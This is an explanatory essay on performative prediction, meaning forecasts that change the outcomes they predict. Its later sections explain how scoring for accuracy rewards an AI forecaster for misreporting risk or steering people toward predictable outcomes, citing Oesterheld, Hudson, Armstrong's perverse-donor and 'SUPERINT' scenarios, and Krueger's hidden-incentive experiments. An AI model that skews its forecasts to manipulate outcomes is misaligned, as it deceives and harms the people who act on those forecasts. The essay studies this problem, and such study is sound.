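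Each version fits the data from the previous version as well as possible, and the forecasts become steadily better calibrated. Meanwhile, the share of banks that suffer a run each month rises from 10 percent to 50 percent.

According to Miller and colleagues, this can happen when the ratio is between one half and 1. If the ratio is below one half and a further condition holds, as it does in the bank examples, a deployed model's loss is a bowl-shaped function of its parameters, and standard methods can find the minimum. They recommend estimating the reaction first and then choosing the model that would do best given that estimate. This requires evidence of how people respond to forecasts other than the current one, and existing records may not contain it, as with the newspaper's bank forecasts.

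### More than one correct answer

The convergence theorem also guarantees a single stable model, but stronger reactions can produce several. Suppose depositors ignore forecasts below 0.3, so the risk stays at 0.1. As the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.7, they become more alarmed and the risk climbs in a straight line to 0.9, where it stays for higher forecasts. The forecast then equals the resulting risk at three values, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

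Retraining leads to whichever outer answer is on the same side of 0.5 as the starting point. From 0.49, the forecasts go to 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.1. From 0.51, they climb to 0.9. An oracle that announces 0.1 and one that announces 0.9 are both perfectly calibrated and both have a squared loss of 0.09, but nine times as many banks suffer a run with the second.

Scoring forecasts by accuracy can even favour the one that leads to a worse outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Suppose that in a group of patients, 30 percent die if treated and 95 percent die if untreated, and that doctors stop treatment when the predicted risk is above 80 percent. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.95 are then both self-consistent.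 Their expected squared losses are 0.21 and 0.0475, so a hospital that picked the forecast with the lower loss would pick the one that leads to more deaths.

The same review also discusses forecasts of early hospital readmission, which work like the graduation forecasts. A high predicted risk prompts help that may prevent the readmission, and if it does, the forecast looks inaccurate because it was useful. Self-consistency is therefore a poor measure of whether a forecast did any good, and when several forecasts are self-consistent, choosing between them requires another rule.

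### What can be computed

A forecaster can easily find a self-consistent answer, even when retraining fails, if the forecast is a single probability and the reaction to it is continuous. The forecaster can announce 0.5 for a while and count how often the event happens. If it happens more than half the time, there is a self-consistent answer above 0.5, and if less, there is one below. Repeating this at the midpoint of the remaining range locates an answer to within 0.001 after ten halvings, although at each step the forecaster must publish a number that may be wrong and wait for enough outcomes.

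Finding many interdependent forecasts at once is much harder, for example when forecasting for a thousand banks whose depositors watch one another. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many strategies, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the reaction is linear. The change is abrupt, since efficient algorithms exist for ratios very slightly above 1. These are worst-case results, so particular problems may still be easy.

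Randomising avoids this difficulty too. A learning algorithm has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average loss comes to match or beat that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a developer runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable however the system reacts, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture brings about.

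Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is one such algorithm for strongly convex losses. In the example of the event that happens only when the forecast is below one half, suppose a forecaster starts at 0.8 and then announces the average of past outcomes. Its next forecasts will be 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, settling near one half with a squared loss of about 0.25. This is the lowest achievable loss in this example, but in Perdomo's counterexample the same forecasts and loss were the worst possible. A developer can't tell from stability alone which situation they are in, and Farina and Perdomo list as an open question the conditions under which stable models are also optimal.

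Developers are often limited mainly by how many models they can deploy. A social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo's later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduced the number of deployments needed to roughly d log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the permitted error. Halving the error now requires a fixed number of extra deployments, whereas earlier methods had to multiply the total number. The paper also showed that if the ratio is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model.

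For high accuracy, no method can do much better than this in the worst case. That is a problem for large neural networks, which can have billions of parameters but can't be deployed billions of times. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues describes a field whose theory is well ahead of its evidence. Most experiments take a fixed dataset and add a simulated reaction. No dataset that the researchers know of records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models, partly because collecting one could be very expensive or unethical. Simple retraining also needs so many fresh samples that they consider it practical mainly in simulations. People who want loans, for example, may take years to adjust their finances to a new model, and until they do, the developer can't tell whether the model is stable.

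## How much published predictions change outcomes

There is little data on deployed models, but researchers have measured how people respond to particular predictions, mostly in elections and schools. The results range from no detectable effect to a 12-point drop in turnout. Some studies measure only an intermediate step, such as what readers believe, and not the outcome itself.

### Election forecasts and turnout

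Simon worried about voters who join the winning side or rally to the losing one. They may also stay at home. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, start from a standard model in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C.

Here P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of having the preferred candidate win, D is the sense of civic duty, and C is the time and effort voting takes. The actual chance of casting the deciding vote in a national election is close to zero, but people tend to overestimate it, so a forecast of an easy win can lower P.

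Forecasts of the probability of winning may influence elections more than ordinary polls do, because they turn small leads into high probabilities. If polls put a candidate at 55 percent of the vote with a margin of error of 6 points, the chance of winning is about 95 percent. But the total error in polls is often about twice the sampling error they report. Doubling the margin to 12 points lowers the chance to about 79 percent, so a forecaster who trusts the reported margin will make the race look much more settled than it is.

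Westwood and colleagues used a survey experiment with 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel to test how election forecasts affect beliefs. Some people saw a candidate's chance of winning, and others saw essentially the same information as a projected vote share with a margin of error. The probabilities made people more certain that the leader would win, and about one person in ten mistook them for vote shares.

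In a separate experiment, people playing a game that simulated elections voted less often as the forecast probability moved away from even odds. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect. This is better evidence about behaviour, but players probably feel little civic duty, so P, the chance that one vote decides the result, may matter more in the game than in a real election.

Survey data give a rough idea of how large the effect could be outside the laboratory. Americans who expected one presidential candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 percent less likely to vote, and in 2016 just over 30 percent of Democrats expected Hillary Clinton to win comfortably. If forecasts had caused all of that confidence, and the confidence had caused the whole difference in voting, forecasts would have lowered Democratic turnout by roughly three quarters of a percentage point. Both assumptions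 are generous, since people had many other reasons to expect her to win.

The largest effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from a change in French voting rules, which let researchers compare elections in which overseas territories voted before and after the release of exit polls. Turnout was 12 points lower when the exit polls came first. However, exit polls are based on votes already cast, so they leave much less doubt than a forecast does. American television networks have also announced winners before voting ended on the West Coast, and studies of these early calls generally find small effects on turnout there.

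Other researchers have told randomly chosen voters that a race was close. This raised turnout among people they reached by telephone, but similar postcards had no detectable effect. Perhaps the recipients threw the postcards away unread. If so, the postcard result would not show whether close races motivate people, but the reaction function for postcards would still be flat.

Lower turnout doesn't change who wins if both sides lose the same share of their voters, so the forecast of the winner is as good as before. Westwood and colleagues argue that these forecasts affect the leading candidate's supporters more, which would make a forecast of victory slightly self-defeating.

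### A mistaken forecast that moved prices

On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts. At about 8:15 p.m., its live forecast gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives. On PredictIt, a betting market, the odds of a Republican victory rose above 50 percent, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts attributed the rise in yields to the forecast because the only open market was in London, where it was one in the morning, and little else was happening.

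This resembles the earlier example of a clerk who types 0.8 by mistake, because the forecast jumped when the Republicans' real prospects had not. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have made the same mistake without FiveThirtyEight. This is also a single event, and a bond price can react within minutes, which most outcomes can't.

### Dropout scores in schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts about the student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

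Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in 2023 and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. Without records of what schools did, it is hard to know whether a weak effect means that teachers ignored the scores or that the help they offered didn't work.

Similar systems have done better elsewhere. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Such experiments measure the effect of the prediction and the help that follows it together, so their results may not apply in a state where schools receive only the prediction.

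Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose that 60 percent of a group of students graduate, and that flagging them as at risk raises this to 62 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment would need more than 9,000 flagged students and as many unflagged ones. Two extra graduates per hundred students might well be worth the cost of the system, but most school districts could never confirm the gain.

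### The outcomes nobody sees

In all of these studies, researchers can observe outcomes only for the predictions that were released. If a school receives a score of 0.3 for a student, it learns whether the student graduates after that score, but not what would have happened after a score of 0.6. The same is true of whole models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data collected under one deployed model generally give no information about how another would perform once deployed. Researchers have to infer the missing outcomes from other cases, and the inference is reliable only to the extent that the cases are similar.

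Varying the predictions at random makes the groups that receive different predictions similar on average. Suppose an oracle announces a 0.1 probability of a run for a randomly chosen half of a large group of similar banks, and 0.3 for the rest. With the reaction function from the bank example, 17.5 percent of the first half and 22.5 percent of the second will suffer a run. Dividing the difference in outcomes, 0.05, by the difference in announcements, 0.2, gives the reaction function's slope of 0.25.

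A threshold, like the newspaper's cut-off between "safe" and "risky" banks, allows a similar comparison without deliberate randomisation. If a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50 percent, students just below the line can be compared with those just above it. The comparison uses only students close to the line, so it needs a large school system to be precise. It may also mislead a district considering moving the line, because tutoring that is enough for a student at 49 percent may make no difference to one at 10 percent.

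Neither method shows what would happen after an announcement far from those already tried. The depositors in the earlier example ignore every forecast below 0.3 and become increasingly alarmed as it rises to 0.7. An experiment that randomised between 0.1 and 0.25 would find no reaction, however many banks it included. Someone might reasonably conclude that the banks were passive, but if an oracle later announced 0.7, the announcement would raise the risk of a run to 90 percent.

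The effect of a forecast that everyone reads is harder to measure. Researchers can show a forecast to some voters and hide it from others, but this measures how it affects one person while the rest of the electorate behaves as usual. If every supporter of the leading candidate hears that the race is safe and some stay at home, the race becomes closer, and people who notice this may decide to vote after all.

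### Performative power

The concept of *performative power* concerns how far an organisation could move people if it chose to. According to Fybish and Susnjak, Hardt and colleagues introduced it as a measure of a firm's impact on people's behaviour. It is the largest value, over all the actions f available to the firm, of

the average over people u of E[d(z(u), zf(u))].

Here z(u) is the data about person u under the firm's current behaviour, zf(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f instead, and d measures how different the two are.

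For a group of banks like the one in the example, d could be the change in the risk of a run. If the oracle currently announces 0.20, the most it can do is announce 1, which raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.40, so its performative power is 0.20. If its operator never lets an announcement move by more than 0.05, its power falls to 0.0125. An obscure blogger with an identical model has almost none. The measure therefore depends on the audience and on what the forecaster may do, and a very accurate forecaster can have little power. (Whether a forecaster has any reason to use its power depends on how it is rewarded.)

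Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt applied this idea to search engines in 2024. A search ranking is partly a prediction of which link a user will want, and users tend to click on whatever comes first. The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged people's search results at random, and used tens of thousands of clicks to estimate how much the order affected what people clicked. Such an experiment can give only a lower bound on performative power, because the search engine could have a larger effect with an arrangement the researchers did not try.

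### How accurate AI forecasters are

An AI forecaster will have more influence if people trust it, and by late 2026 the best systems had earned a good deal of trust. The main benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, GPT-4.5 had an average squared loss of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

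The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about several systems in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A one-sided test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for parity is weaker for those systems.

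*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives later scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems, 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for the public. On this scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50 percent scores 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a squared loss of about 0.097, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent, so the best forecasters do much better than guessing but are still far from perfect.

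The comparison is weaker because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, on different questions, and the statistical adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable over time. Hatch makes this objection in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* on behalf of Good Judgment, a company that supplies human superforecasters.

Half of the overall score comes from prediction-market questions, and *The copier line* points out that this half of the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 questions. The other half is based on 521 questions generated from databases.

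The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

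In the separate Metaculus Cup, an AI system came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer competition, with other bots in fourth and fifth place.

AI forecasters have also done well at predicting company earnings. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) collected predictions from the startup Samaya for 50 large companies before they announced their results. Samaya was closer than the consensus of Wall Street analysts for 40 of them, although the test covered only one quarter. AI forecasters are clearly weaker at predicting AI itself. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then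 did.

None of these results shows how people would react to the forecasts. Samaya's forecasts were recorded in a journalist's spreadsheet and could not affect Coca-Cola's earnings, because the quarter had already ended. Benchmarks mostly test forecasters on systems that don't react to their forecasts, and a forecaster could top every leaderboard without accounting for its own influence.

### Who uses the forecasts

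Samaya's clients include banks and hedge funds. The Czech National Bank has a machine-learning model that predicts quarterly economic growth with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

Other developers trade on their forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one founder told Alexander an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Ordinary readers can also afford forecasts. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast of whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and put the chance at 7 percent, while a human superforecaster put it at 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

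No study appears to have measured how AI forecasts affect markets or anyone's decisions. The trading profits suggest that the forecasts may move prices, because a bot that buys underpriced bets pushes their prices towards its own forecast, and the Kalshi founder said that the easy profits there had run out. But this is one trader's account of prices, and a forecast can move the price of a bet on an election without affecting the result.

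In one anecdote, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chances of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause to which Alexander's allies had committed much of their money and energy. They answered 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander admitted to an "uh oh" moment but did not give up, reasoning that the question was too unusual for the forecasters to be reliable. If the treaty's supporters had believed the numbers and stopped working on it, its chances would presumably have fallen further.

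To account for such reactions, a forecaster has to answer conditional questions such as "How likely is a run if the oracle announces 0.6?" When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they were still noticeably worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that a year later experts still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters. Even a forecaster that is good at conditional questions may answer the wrong one, by treating the announcement as evidence about the bank's loans rather than as an intervention.

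The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and play on, so they can observe outcomes that would be missing in real life. In principle, they could also show the players different forecasts in different runs and measure the players' reaction function directly.

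## How rewarding accuracy can reward influence

A forecaster with a large audience can change what people do, and rewarding it for accuracy may give it a reason to do so. Developers usually train and choose forecasters for accuracy, and a forecaster can become more accurate either by predicting events better or by making them easier to predict.

### Why a false forecast can score best

The bank's oracle gets its best expected score by announcing 0.05, which is false, and not the self-consistent 0.20. Splitting the expected loss into the squared error, (q − g)², and the uncertainty about the event, g(1 − g), shows where the advantage comes from:

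| Announcement | Risk of a run | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1500 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |
| 0.05 | 0.1625 | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.0014 | 0.1523 | 0.1538 |
| 0.20 | 0.2000 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.60 | 0.3000 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.3000 |

Compared with 0.20, announcing 0.05 adds 0.0127 in error and saves 0.0239 in uncertainty.

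Small departures from the truth add especially little error relative to the uncertainty they remove. If the oracle lowers its announcement from 0.20 to 0.19, the error term rises by less than 0.0001, because it is the square of a small number. The uncertainty falls by 0.0015, about 27 times as much.

The same incentive exists under any strictly proper scoring rule, because an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's true probability. For squared loss and log loss, the expected score is worst at a probability of one half, where the event is hardest to predict, so a forecaster that can influence the probability gains by moving it away from one half.

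In the example, this happens to mean fewer bank runs. But if the bank were much weaker, with a risk of 0.6 + 0.25q, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.80 and the best-scoring one would be 0.95, which would raise the risk from 0.80 to almost 0.84. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) repeats a grim version of the point, that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

### How large the error can be

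Self-consistent forecasts almost never get the best score. For a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 to get it, a tiny change in the announcement must leave an honest forecaster's expected score unchanged. This happens only if depositors ignore tiny changes at that point or the forecast is exactly at the bottom of the curve. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such a coincidence has probability zero when a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't concentrate on special cases.

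Their analysis also gives the size of the error. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q. For squared loss, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, this is −q(1 − q). If the best-scoring announcement is not 0 or 1, it satisfies

q − g(q) = g′(q) · G′(q) / G″(q),

where g′ is the slope of the reaction function, G′ is the slope of the score curve, and G″ measures how sharply that curve bends. The error is large when the forecaster has a lot of influence and a lot to gain from using it, and small when the rule punishes mistakes heavily.

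For squared loss, G′/G″ is q − 0.5. The bank's oracle therefore understates the risk by 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125. For any oracle facing this reaction function, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most half the slope, or 0.125. Log loss leads to a smaller error, at most about 0.22 times the slope. An oracle with the best possible log loss would announce about 0.13, and the actual risk would be 0.18.

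The two losses can also differ in whether they reward announcing zero risk. If the risk is 0.2 + 0.4q, announcing zero gives the lowest expected squared loss, even though one bank in five will then suffer a run. Log loss rules this out because its penalty is infinite when an event happens that the forecaster called impossible.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for yes-or-no events, a developer who knows how strongly people can react can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error as small as the developer likes. The curve G must bend sharply everywhere relative to its slope, as an exponential curve does. For instance, if G′(q) is exp(25q), the error is the slope of the reaction divided by 25. The best-scoring announcement for the bank is then about 0.213, and the true risk is 0.203.

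However, a model trained on that rule might forecast low risks badly, because the rule penalizes the same small mistake about 22,000 times as much when the true risk is 0.6 as when it is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

With three or more outcomes, such as no run, a partial run and a collapse, no scoring rule works for every reaction of a given strength. A forecast can be wrong in a direction that the rule barely penalizes, while depositors' reaction shifts the true probabilities in a direction that the rule rewards. As the reaction weakens, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion.

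To see how large typical errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions for events with five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. Errors were larger when people reacted more strongly, but depended even more on how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. Real readers may not react like these random examples, so the figures mainly show that large errors can occur without a contrived example.

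### Choosing among forecasts that come true

Even if the oracle could announce only self-consistent forecasts, some of them could score better than others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a self-consistent forecast that lies between others always scores worse than at least one of them. For the depositors who ignore forecasts below 0.3 and panic above it, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, so an oracle with the best possible score would never announce 0.5. Squared loss gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same score. The exponential rule above gives a better score to 0.9, which makes runs the most likely of the three, and its mirror image gives a better score to 0.1.

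This kind of influence is also harder to detect. If an oracle announces 0.05 for each of a thousand banks like the one in the first example, about 162 of them will suffer a run instead of 50, and anyone who counts the runs will notice the error. If it announces 0.9 for each bank in the second example, about 900 will suffer a run, as predicted, so the forecasts will look accurate.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about this choice. A startup is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics, and its founder sees the machine as an impartial observer. An intern objects that people will act on its answers, that several answers might each be valid, and that something has to determine which one it gives.

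Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, the outcome it leads to can be strange. In Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors*, a rich donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the donation. Whatever the prediction, the donor tears up the cheque and gives £1 less than predicted. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Both answers stay the same whatever the amount on the original cheque, and even if the £1 is changed to a penny.

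The donor is an extreme case because the donation rises by a full pound for every extra pound predicted. When the outcome changes linearly with the forecast, the self-consistent forecast is the baseline divided by 1 minus the slope. With the bank's slope of 0.25, the forecast is a third higher than the baseline. With a slope of 0.9, it is ten times the baseline, so a baseline risk of 5 percent becomes 50 percent.

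Armstrong concedes that few donors behave like this, and worries more about forecasts that give people new ideas. In one example, the owner of a company that makes a profit of $100,000 a year asks a very capable AI to predict next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it, which makes the answer correct. If it answers ten million, the owner may look for the one project that could possibly earn that much and put everything into it. In a more exotic example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. When letters are numbered by their place in the alphabet, these digits spell "SUPERINT", which prompts the owner to build a superintelligence that earns exactly that sum.

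A commenter on the essay objected that a simple sequence predictor could never find such answers, because nothing like them appears in its training data. Armstrong agreed that a predictor was unlikely to find them suddenly, but feared that it might gradually learn to manipulate people, starting with ordinary forecasts that slightly change their behavior. Whether that would happen depends on how the predictor learns.

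### What ordinary training rewards

Developers train most neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. Suppose a developer trains the bank's oracle this way while it is publishing forecasts. After each announcement q, the developer records whether there was a run (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and adjusts q so that (q − y)² would have been smaller for the same y. The slope of this loss is 2(q − y), which averages

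2(q − g(q)) = 1.5q − 0.3.

The adjustment is zero at q = 0.20, so training leads to the self-consistent forecast. When the depositors' reaction is included, the slope of the expected loss is q − 0.05, which is zero at q = 0.05. The two differ because the adjustment leaves out the announcement's effect on whether a run happens.

With the same loss, a *policy gradient* method, a common form of reinforcement learning, would instead reach 0.05. The oracle would vary its announcements a little, and the developer would make the ones that scored well more likely. Announcements near 0.05 score best on average, partly because they calm depositors, and the method doesn't distinguish this influence from good forecasting. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same is true of a system that learns the average score of each possible announcement and picks the one with the highest.

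But reinforcement learning doesn't create the incentive by itself. If the oracle trains on old records, its announcements can't prevent the runs in them, because those runs have already happened. Every method then teaches the oracle to forecast 0.15, which is correct for a bank whose depositors don't hear its forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that other methods also lead to self-consistent forecasts or come close. One is a no-regret learning algorithm, provided that the developer compares each forecast with the alternatives on the runs that actually happened. If each alternative instead gets credit for the runs it would have prevented, the algorithm has to find 0.05. A prediction market comes close to a self-consistent price if every trader is small, because a trader who can barely move the price can't profit much from the price's effect on the outcome.

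The essay *Predictors as Agents* claimed that even ordinary training would favour predictable outcomes. In its example, Bob suspects a colleague, Alice, of plotting against him and consults a predictive model. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The essay argued that the model would settle on whichever outcome was easier to predict.

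The essay's author later added a note saying this was wrong. Suppose the model gives the first story a 70 percent chance and the second 30 percent, and samples its predictions accordingly. Bob and Alice will then act out the first story 70 percent of the time, so the data match the model's probabilities and training doesn't push them either way. Training will improve the model's predictions within each story, but won't make the easier story more common. The probabilities may still drift. The author expects simpler stories to become more likely, but because models learn them more readily, not because training is searching for a better score.

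Some researchers want systems to be *myopic*, meaning that they optimise only their current score and ignore effects on later ones. A myopic oracle wouldn't announce high risks this month to drive weak banks out of business and make next month's forecasts easier. But this isn't enough in the bank example, because announcing 0.05 improves the score of that same forecast. Training also has to exclude the announcement's effect on the outcome through the depositors.

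### Four routes to influence

If gradient descent ignores that path, it is fair to ask how a predictor could come to exploit it. Hudson lists four ways.

One way a model might come to influence outcomes is through search. It would consider several possible announcements, estimate the score each would get, and report the best. A developer might build it to do this, or it might learn to during training. The bank's oracle would then simulate the depositors, find that announcing 0.05 calms them, and announce it, even if its training had never rewarded influence.

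Selection by something other than gradient descent can also reward influence. A company might deploy several versions of an oracle and keep the most accurate, or customers might abandon the less accurate ones. Suppose one version always announces 0.20 and another always announces 0.05, each in a different country with its own banks. The second has the lower expected loss, so the company would tend to keep it, although it misreports the risk. If the company graded both on banks whose depositors had seen only the announcement of 0.20, the honest version would score better. Selection therefore rewards influence only when each version is graded on outcomes it helped to cause.

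In this case the pressure is also weak. Runs are so random that each version would need about 5,300 forecasts before the difference in average loss was twice its standard error. A company comparing a few hundred forecasts would be choosing mostly by luck. Selection would be much more effective if forecasters had more influence on outcomes.

The third route is generalisation. A model trained entirely on historical data may learn either to report what it believes or to report whatever will score best. On passive data the two rules give identical answers, as the habit and forecasting theories did while the government kept its subsidy rule. The rules' answers differ only after deployment, when the model can affect the outcome. Reporting beliefs seems simpler to learn, because the model doesn't have to consider the consequences of its report, but that is a guess about training.

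Oesterheld and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a model tries only to make its report match its beliefs, but those beliefs take account of the report it is about to make. The model would keep revising its report until the report matched its beliefs, giving a self-consistent forecast. If there were several such forecasts, the one it reached would depend on its initial report.

In the last route Hudson describes, developers may someday build powerful models without gradient-based training, and the reassuring calculation above would not apply to them.

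Hudson also tested what happens when training does follow the path through people's decisions. In a small simulation, a model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a user chose among them based on the predictions. Hudson let the gradient run through the user's choice, so the model could lower its loss by steering the user towards actions with predictable results. The model became more accurate on the chosen actions, but its accuracy over all eight improved at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When Hudson took a model that had already learned to steer and blocked that path, further training reduced the steering. This confirms that the path matters, but Hudson created it on purpose, so the experiment is little evidence of how often it arises by accident.

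### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the best-known test of accidental incentives. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. A present incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. The incentive to announce 0.05 is present but hidden for an oracle trained by gradient descent while it publishes forecasts, and absent for one trained on old records.

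Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests in which a system that could detect the incentive would almost certainly act on it. In one, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for both is best for the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the same one every round lowers the average total squared loss per round from 2 to about 1.25.

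Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many models in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the models often learned to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later. The loss was the same, but the copying step compared models after their earlier predictions had changed their circumstances, so it could select for influence even though the gradient steps could not.

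The other test is a game that an agent plays against its own past choices. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains one point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages zero, and one that never cooperates averages minus a half. The researchers trained agents to maximize only their score in the current round, so the agents should never have cooperated. Again, agents passed the test under ordinary training but often failed it under population-based training.

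Failures occurred even when the algorithm compared agents after every round. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current reward tends to be higher, and the algorithm copies it. *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from experience, made a similar mistake without a population. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher anyway. It then credited the current action with the effect of the earlier one. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. This is the same confusion between observing and intervening as in the example of the prize and the frog, and here it made a supposedly myopic system act as though it cared about the future. However, this happened only when the agents were started in a particular way. Otherwise, they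 always learned not to cooperate.

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*. The models rotate through copies of the environment, so when one model makes the future easier, another benefits. This works for the same reason as grading both bank oracles on the same banks. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the normal level in both tests, although agents in small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With Q-learning, it prevented the failures completely.

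It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where the models predicted which of ten types of article a user would click on. Seeing an article at the top of the page increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the models accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

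The researchers had built these reactions into the simulation, so some change in the audience was inevitable. They wanted to know whether population-based training would increase it. It did, but only among models that were more than 60 percent accurate. Less accurate models changed their users less under population-based training than under ordinary training. Context swapping had little effect on the changes, perhaps because the copies of the audience soon became so different that a good model for one was a bad model for another.

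These experiments show that a developer can reveal a hidden incentive by adding an outer layer of selection, without changing the loss. They used tiny models and environments designed to contain the incentive, so they don't establish how strong the effect is in large systems.

### From incentives to behaviour in language models

A language model first learns from text that people have already written, so this stage gives it no incentive to influence anything. Later stages may create one. Murphy and co-authors expected non-myopic behaviour in models fine-tuned on human feedback, because this training rewards whole passages and not just the next token. A model can then benefit from choosing an early sentence that makes the rest of its answer easier to write well. The researchers ran an early experiment to look for this behaviour.

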